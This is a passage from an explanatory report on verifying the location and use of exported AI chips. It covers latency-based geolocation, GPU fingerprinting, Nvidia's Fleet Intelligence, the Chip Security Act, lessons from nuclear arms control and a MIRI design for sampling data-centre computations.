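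Avellar gives a high rating to asking owners to send in particular chips at short notice, which nobody yet does for export controls. Officials would choose serial numbers at random, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If a tenth of an owner's chips had gone abroad, a request for 30 would include at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time. The method would still work if owners knew everything about it except which numbers would be chosen. The staff who receive the chips would have to recognise replicas. The method also needs a register of who owns which chips, so it would not find chips whose owners are unknown.

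A verifier should advertise its whistleblower programme, because an engineer who has never heard of it will not call, but it must keep each caller's name secret. Undercover work is easier to compromise, because a trial may reveal both the officer's identity and how the officer won the smugglers' trust.

### How a delay becomes a distance

A location check relies on the fact that signals take time to travel. In optical fibre they cover about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a reference server sends a chip a question and receives the reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres:

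maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Slow equipment or an indirect cable makes the chip look further away than it is, but nothing can make the signal travel faster than light. A cautious verifier would therefore calculate the distance using the speed of light in air, about 300,000 kilometres a second, in case part of the route is by radio. A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds can then be at most 1,500 kilometres away.

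How useful reply timing is depends on where the chip should be. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore shows that the chip is not in mainland China. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Taipei would not rule out mainland China, because the coast of Fujian is less than 200 kilometres away. To rule it out, the reply would have to arrive within about one millisecond, and delays from ordinary network equipment could take up much of that time.

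*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how to combine a chip's distances from several reference servers to narrow down the region where it could be. *GeoFINDR* (2025), a design for checking ordinary cloud servers, measures delays to known machines near the location the operator declares. Estimates based on normal internet speeds are more precise than those based on the strict physical limit, but easier to mislead. Avellar warns that an owner with unusually fast connections could make a chip seem to be in the wrong place, and that someone who controls a reference server could falsify the measurements.

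Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to a figure from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to identify the country in most cases, but a judge will want an address before issuing a search warrant.

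Avellar estimates that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the reference servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The check does not work while chips are in transit or in storage, because they have to be switched on and connected to reply. A smuggled chip may therefore stop replying. That is a useful lead, since the verifier can give the police the chip's serial number, last declared owner and date of last reply without exposing anyone. But chips also stop replying when they break. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia processors at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would lose about 450 a year to ordinary failures.

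### Why the chip needs a key nobody can copy

A quick reply proves only that something near the server answered. If the owner could copy a chip's secret key into another device, that device could answer from Kuala Lumpur while the chip was in use elsewhere. Each chip therefore needs its own key, one that even a well-equipped laboratory cannot extract by taking the chip apart.

Present chips may not meet that standard. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that the security system holding Nvidia's keys was not designed to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. They propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Before a chip is sold, the verifier would run a test program on it with many starting numbers and store the results. Later, the verifier would send the chip one of those numbers and check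 that its answer matched the stored result.

Tee and Happel tried this on 24 Nvidia H200 chips rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two starting numbers, 480 runs in all, and used eight of every ten runs as the stored record. They identified the right chip from a single new run 98.8 per cent of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, they identified every chip, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 per cent.

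This is a promising result from a small test. If the single-run error rate stayed at 1.2 per cent in a fleet of 100,000 chips, the verifier would misidentify about 1,200 of them. Tee and Happel expect a larger fleet to need more runs per chip. They have not yet established whether the fingerprints survive transport or changes in temperature, or whether an attacker could imitate them.

The test also measured only identity, and combining it with a distance measurement looks difficult. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the verifier has to subtract from the reply time. If that running time varied by 1 per cent, the error would be 29 milliseconds, which would put the distance estimate off by about 2,900 kilometres.

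The method does require some secrecy. The verifier must protect its stored answers, because anyone who stole them could reply without the chip. Tee and Happel also suggest developing many different test programs, so that a cheater who had beaten the known ones would worry about the next. Relying on undisclosed tests might conflict with Kerckhoffs's principle, but they do no harm as an extra layer.

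Someone tested the basic idea earlier by building a location check for the H100. Avellar calls it a rudimentary prototype and gives no error figures.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, as an open-source program that customers install on their servers and that sends operating data to an Nvidia cloud service. It supports three generations of chips but provides cryptographic proof of identity only for the two newest, which excludes the H100s and H200s in Operation Gatekeeper. An early TRT World report, *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, said the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers.

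On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and TecnoAndroid notes that it did not explain how it would check locations during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for refusing.

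The tool should help an honest cloud company show an export officer that its chips are where it said they would be, but someone holding smuggled chips will not install it. It also matters who does the checking. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the company had "counted every one" of its chips at Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and Huang may be right, but a court would give more weight to a count by someone who had not sold the chips.

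China's cybersecurity regulator has asked whether location features in chips could give the United States a back door, which Nvidia denies. Under an international agreement, China could reasonably ask to read the code and run some of the reference servers itself. Neither would make the method less effective as long as the keys stayed in the chips.

The US Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measure will probably become law, but neither chamber had voted on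 the final text at that point.

Even then, chips might not have to report their location. A July 2025 version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists signal checks as one option alongside site audits, certification by American companies, and other methods the Commerce Department may choose. The committee's March 2026 version gives the department up to a year to impose a requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, points out that the text calls the audits "periodic", which would permit a fixed timetable, and that an owner who knows the date can arrange to have the right chips in the building.

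In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's staff put nothing in writing. Nvidia's announcement of a tool two weeks later makes his account easier to believe, but it doesn't show that the tool withstands a determined smuggler.

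### Devices that answer only yes or no

Inspectors who measure something on site usually learn more than they need to. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried to solve this with information barriers, devices that take a sensitive measurement and show the inspector only whether the object passes. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes two American examples. CIVET analyses radiation from a nuclear warhead with simple hardware and jointly developed software that both sides can examine. TRIS does a similar job with custom hardware.

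In a project that began in 2007, Britain and Norway built a barrier that measured radiation and showed a red or green light. In their main exercise, in Norway in June 2009, Norwegian specialists played a nuclear-armed state called Torland that was dismantling a bomb, and British specialists played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the bomb's plutonium, because Britain could not show Norway anything about a real weapon. VERTIC, a London organisation that studies verification, observed the exercise.

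The exercise suggested that inspectors could follow an object through dismantlement without learning its design. Convincing both sides that nobody had tampered with the barrier was harder. The host worries that the barrier stores secrets, while the inspector worries that it will show a green light whatever is in the box. A partial remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspector pick one to use and another to take apart. But Cankaya writes that in three decades researchers have not managed to build mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips.

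An information barrier for a data centre could be fairly simple if it only had to answer a simple question. For example, it could add up the power meter readings and show green if the total fitted the declared number of chips, or red if it didn't. Both governments could publish the design. However, a red light would be poor evidence for a search warrant, because the judge would want to know how far the total was over the limit and whether a faulty meter could explain it. The agreement would therefore need a rule for revealing more after a red light.

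### What rehearsals can test

The largest rehearsal of an arms control inspection took place in Jordan in November and December 2014. The organisation preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty sent inspectors to search about 1,000 square kilometres near the Dead Sea for signs of an imaginary underground explosion. Some 200 people took part over five weeks, including a team that played the inspected state and negotiated over access. The inspectors used 15 of the 17 techniques the treaty allows, such as listening for aftershocks and testing for radioactive gas. Afterwards the organisation's head, Lassina Zerbo, said it was hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion.

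The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty names its inspection techniques openly, but a state that has set off a bomb cannot easily prevent the aftershocks or recover all of the gas. The techniques therefore fit Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should work even when the adversary knows how it works. But Zerbo's claim is stronger than the exercise can support, because the treaty's organisation wrote the scenario, prepared the evidence and judged the result. The treaty has not entered into force, so no inspector has yet tried the techniques on a government that is trying to hide a test.

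An exercise with a willing host can show whether the equipment works, how long a search takes and whether the rules of access make sense. It cannot show whether a guilty host would let inspectors in. It also cannot show how often inspectors would miss evidence, because the people hiding it want the exercise to be useful and face no punishment if it is found. Hosts also behave differently when the secrets are imaginary, as in the British and Norwegian exercise, where the participants had no reason to fear that a leak would help someone bomb them.

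Rivals have occasionally tested verification methods on each other. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear test in Kazakhstan and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. The two governments had disagreed about how best to measure the size of an explosion, and each could try its preferred method at the other's site. They agreed on new verification rules two years later. The experiment covered only announced explosions, so it is more like counting chips in a declared data centre than finding a hidden data centre.

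### MIRI's design for rivals who expect cheating

Cankaya's 2026 working paper for MIRI asks how the United States and China could check what chips in a declared data centre are computing. Cankaya assumes the worst of both sides. The host government and all its companies may be conspiring to cheat, and the verifying government may be trying to steal their models. The proposed system works in four steps:

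1. Simple devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving groups of AI servers and compute a hash of it. Only the hashes leave the building.
2. The host keeps the original data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the host feeds the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside the data centre.
4. At least three independent systems, one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party, repeat the computation and check it against the rules. They release a result only if they agree.

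Every part of this design can be public. The host does not know which hashes the verifier will pick, and once it finds out, it can no longer change the record without changing the hash. The verifier can also examine old records with new software, so a cheater would also have to fool detection methods developed later.

The sampling is efficient because its power to detect violations depends on the number of checks, not on the size of the data centre. If a share p of the records breaks the rules, the chance of finding at least one violation in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)^n. After 300 clean checks, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 1 per cent of the records break the rules, and after 3,000, less than 0.1 per cent.

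Cankaya applies this to a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day. The host would set aside 100 chips to produce zero-knowledge proofs. These cryptographic proofs show that a result is correct without revealing the data, so they could replace the sealed computers. The 100 chips could check about 11,000 requests a day, and a day without failures would rule out a violation rate above 0.028 per cent of requests.

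That 0.028 per cent is almost 5 million of the 17 billion requests. A host that sent one million forbidden requests a day would have about a 48 per cent chance of being caught on the first day and about a 99 per cent chance within a week. The system would therefore be good at catching steady cheating, but could easily miss a few thousand requests from someone designing a weapon. These figures assume that every check of a forbidden request detects the violation, and they are for a small model. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs.

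| Part of the system | What someone has demonstrated | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Stock exchanges and telephone companies copy traffic on a large scale | A tap with fixed circuits that two rival states would both accept |
| Repeating a computation | Cankaya exactly reproduced the arithmetic of a small model | Doing this fast enough for leading models |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Researchers proved one pass through a mid-sized model in 803 seconds on one chip | Exact reproduction of the original arithmetic inside a proof |
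| Sealed computers | Nuclear information barriers do much simpler analysis | Three systems that distrust each other and withstand attack |
| Judging what a computation was for | An AI inspector told training from ordinary use in a demonstration | An inspector that people cannot trick |

Most of the parts exist in some form, but the complete system does not. Cankaya presents the paper as a draft and asks experts to find its mistakes. The plan does not explain how to install the equipment securely, depends on cameras and perhaps guards to prevent tampering, and would not find an undeclared warehouse.

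Cankaya also leaves the investigation of a failed check, where the police would come in, for others to design. A failed check might mean cheating, a software fault, or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, and Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to tell these apart. If the host were a private company, the hashes could be a good basis for a referral. The verifier could give a prosecutor the hash of a suspicious record, and the prosecutor could ask a judge to order the company to produce that record. The verifier would not need to see the record, and the hash would reveal any alteration. The agreement could also treat deleting the record as a violation.

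Engineers have begun to test parts of such systems on real hardware. The engineering firm Amodo is combining network taps with repeated computation on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The startup Lucid Computing is fitting monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded red team, paid to defeat the system, will attack it. The red team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes. That makes Lucid's trial more demanding than a test with a cooperative host, but a cheating government would have more money and time than the red team and would keep any successful attack secret.
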